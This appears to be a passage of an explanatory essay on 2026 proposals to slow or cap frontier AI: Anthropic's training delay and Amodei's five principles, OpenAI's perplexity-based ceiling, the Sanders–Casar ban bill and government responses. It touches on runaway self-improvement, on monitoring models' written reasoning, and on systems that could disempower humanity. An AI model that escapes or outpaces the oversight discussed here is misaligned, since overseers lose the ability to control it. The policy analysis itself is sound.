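During the six weeks, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued.

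*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks is substantial compared with a three-month lead, but not compared with the recent acceleration. If Anthropic's research now runs at twice its earlier pace, a year with six weeks of no research would still produce 46 × 2 = 92 weeks of progress at the old rate, or about 21 months.

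Neither company stopped selling new models for long. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, says that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same month that it announced the delay. Anthropic sold shares to the public that November. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

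Still, both companies gave up several weeks of work on their most valuable products without waiting for a rival to do the same. That counts against the claim that competition makes any restraint impossible, but it doesn't show that either company would hold back for a year while the other carried on.

### Amodei's five principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for a law on frontier models. Mynavi News describes them in the most detail.

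1. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before they start training it and before they use it internally, as well as before they release it. They would also have to publish serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or testers it approves, would examine models and could block their release, internal use or training if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees.
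4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the agency could extend the wait.
5. Models that reached certain levels of ability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, and the agency could stop training or deployment if they did not.

States could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the federal law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

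The waiting period is the most original of these proposals. It would set a minimum time between generations, which would prevent an explosion in the mathematical sense. Even if AI systems did all the other work instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment, which would allow 26. During the wait, its staff may still use the new model for safety research.

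A waiting period is also fairly easy to enforce, like the age limit on machines in *Erewhon*, because nobody has to judge whether a particular model is dangerous. Someone would still have to judge whether it is "much more capable", and a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in steps that are each too small to count. It could also continue the research with its previous model while it waits, which would make the waiting period less burdensome and less effective.

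Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise about safety. The first reason applies only to a pause that leaves some countries out, while the other two apply even to a global one. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that covered all relevant parties, and objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes AI can be built safely nor how he would find out that he was wrong.

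This position is in some tension with the fifth principle. If no developer could meet the safety standard for the next level of ability, the agency could stop them all, and the result would be a pause. Amodei may expect that developers will always meet the standards eventually, so that his law would only slow them down. If he is wrong, it would stop them without a separate decision to do so.

### Critics of Amodei's plan

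Most published criticism of the plan is that it is too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he had thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50, and he now thinks it is more like 85. He imagines that runaway self-improvement takes six generations of models to reach a dangerous level. Six waits would total only 84 days under the company's experiment, at 14 days each, but between 12 and 18 months under the law Amodei proposes. Häggström's complaint therefore applies much more strongly to the experiment than to the law.

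Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI also objects to the law, saying that nothing in it would prevent progress from speeding up dramatically (Common Dreams, 2026). He is right if other work currently takes up most of the time needed for each generation. A company that now needs six months per generation could double its pace before a 90-day wait held it back.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell what a new model might do, so approving models one at a time could legitimize dangerous work. This is a serious problem for the second and fifth principles, which depend on judging what a model might do, but much less so for a fixed waiting period. thezvi adds that a reluctant company could easily manipulate its own risk reports.

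Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have supported was an industry draft in October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it threatened imminent catastrophe. He predicts that Anthropic will oppose strong bills in practice. The Congress that meets in January 2027 may test this prediction.

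Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he objected that nobody would check the officials who could switch AI off, and that large companies would write rules only they could afford to follow. The first objection applies to any strong regulator. The second is weaker against rules that cover only frontier models, since a small company would not have to follow them until it had the money to train one, though the rules might make it harder for the company to catch up.

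### OpenAI's proposal for a ceiling

The idea of limiting how intelligent AI may become had come up in early October at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reported hearing several speakers favour it, but could not name them under the conference's rules. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, pointed out that no laboratory or country could enforce such a limit alone, and that the American government opposed it.

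Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly adopted the idea a few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared. Their statement, which OpenAI published, proposes limiting how far superintelligence exceeds people and requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

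Amodei's plan mainly limits how fast AI improves, while OpenAI's also limits how far it goes. The difference would matter most if researchers learned to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Amodei's conditions would then be easier to meet, and development could continue indefinitely. Altman and Brockman argue that some limit should remain, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. But Amodei proposes a number of days and an agency to enforce them, while OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI also leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what governments would do.

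### How perplexity works

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before each word fragment, the model assigns a probability to every possible fragment. Engineers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the fragment that actually came next, and average this over a long text outside its training data. Perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of this average, which is called the log-perplexity.

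For example, suppose a model gives the right fragment a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second time. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69 and 2.08, and their average is 1.39. The perplexity is therefore *e*^1.39, or 4, which means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options. If the model gave the right fragment a probability of 1 every time, the perplexity would be 1.

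OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives log-perplexities for several models on the company's own computer code. Microsoft has since reported a score for one of its models on the same data. The last two columns are calculated from these scores.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
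| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.82 | 2.3 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50 to 51% |

Pachocki argues that new abilities have repeatedly appeared as this number fell, though nobody could predict which ones. He thinks AI systems might make many discoveries about pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, and that progress on monitoring these systems would probably be too slow to keep up. He therefore proposes that developers agree not to pass a certain score until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as finding a replacement for today's practice of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

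A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on training compute, such as the one in MIRI's draft agreement. Better training methods would weaken a compute limit, but if they improve a model's predictions, they bring the model closer to a perplexity limit. Engineers can also track perplexity during training and stop before the model reaches the limit.

### Weaknesses of perplexity as a limit

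Perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable. Reasoning in steps before answering lets a model solve far harder problems but doesn't change its perplexity score. thezvi observes that the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 hardly differ, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In between, METR's time horizon for OpenAI's models rose more than fortyfold. Most of that progress would not have counted toward a cap on perplexity.

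Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into fragments differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 fragments with an average log-perplexity of 0.8, and another splits it into 200 fragments with an average of 1.0. Both totals are 200, so the models predict the text equally well, but the second has a worse score. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests dividing by the number of bytes instead, which would solve this problem, though companies would still have to agree on which text to use. OpenAI uses its own private code, so few outsiders can check its scores.

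Even with an agreed text, companies would still have an incentive to cheat. They normally want a low perplexity, but under a cap, a company might prefer a test that made its model look less capable than it was.

The lowest possible score is also unknown, because some of any text is unpredictable. If the minimum for OpenAI's code were 0.60, a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would close a fifth of the remaining gap, about the same proportion as the much larger fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Regulators would have to set ever finer limits without knowing how much difference each step made.

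Perplexity also has no obvious human level, which is a problem for a limit on how far AI exceeds people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next fragment of text than even quite small language models. A limit set at the human score would have banned models that could barely hold a conversation. Altman and Brockman propose combining perplexity with other tests, which would have to provide the comparison with people.

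Ajeya Cotra of METR still welcomed the publication of OpenAI's scores and called perplexity a natural basis for limits. Publishing the scores before there is any agreement could also do harm, as the race models suggest. Pachocki acknowledged that the scores would help competitors but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

### A promise never to build it

Altman and Brockman also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. It is remarkable for the leaders of such a company to treat not building superintelligence as a real option. Amodei did the same when he promised to stop if safety proves impossible.

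Under both promises, the company itself decides whether the condition has been met. An executive who has spent billions of dollars on a model, and who thinks a rival is close behind, has strong reasons to conclude that it hasn't. Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause was much more detailed, and the company changed it when its position in the race made keeping it a disadvantage. OpenAI itself complains that it must make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. This is the situation in the trust game, where a promise is worth most if others can verify it.

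### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves them. The United States would also seek agreements with other countries to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

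Descriptions of the ban differ on whether it covers AI that only matches human ability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. An Associated Press report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the system has to exceed human ability. Both also mention a separate test, which covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

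If a system only has to match human performance to count as superintelligence, the bill bans human-level AI too. It might even ban models already on sale, which do as well as most people on many tasks, depending on whether "human" means an average person or an expert. Because the agency would have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, companies might then lose products that hundreds of millions of people use. If a system must exceed human ability, a developer could legally build one exactly as capable as a person and run a million copies. Neither version requires a system to greatly exceed the best human performance, so both set the line well below the usual meaning of superintelligence.

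The dates may explain the difference. The sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September 2026, but their summary was online by 11 September. Perrigo (2026) had reported on 8 September, in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, that American and British lawmakers were seeking such bans. Sanders and Casar may have narrowed the definition before the unveiling, or the Associated Press may have simplified it, but a court would follow the bill's wording.

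The bill had little chance in a Congress with a Republican majority, and it lapses if it has not passed by the end of that Congress in early January. Democrats won the November elections and will control the next Congress. Some of them want to act quickly, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who has called for a pause and a ban that "can't wait until 2027". But the president can veto a bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override him.

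### Governments since 2023

Britain is unlikely to act first. Bills there seldom become law without the government's support, and the government's 7 September update on AI policy listed no bill on frontier models. A week later, a parliamentary committee on human rights called for a general AI law and a single regulator.

American policy has changed direction repeatedly. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models completely, but in September 2026 he ordered state officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies.

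On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and it doesn't limit what the companies may build.

Trump had said a few days earlier that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In November, he opposed any rules that would "control or stifle" the technology but added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA, the American government's overseas broadcaster. His administration has been willing to restrict AI for national security, but so far not to slow its development. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models on national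 security grounds, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts.

Talks with China have made some progress on narrower questions. In September, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After the two presidents met again in China in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks mentions this. Such an agreement would extend a 2024 commitment by Biden and Xi to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons. None of these understandings limits how capable a model either country may train.
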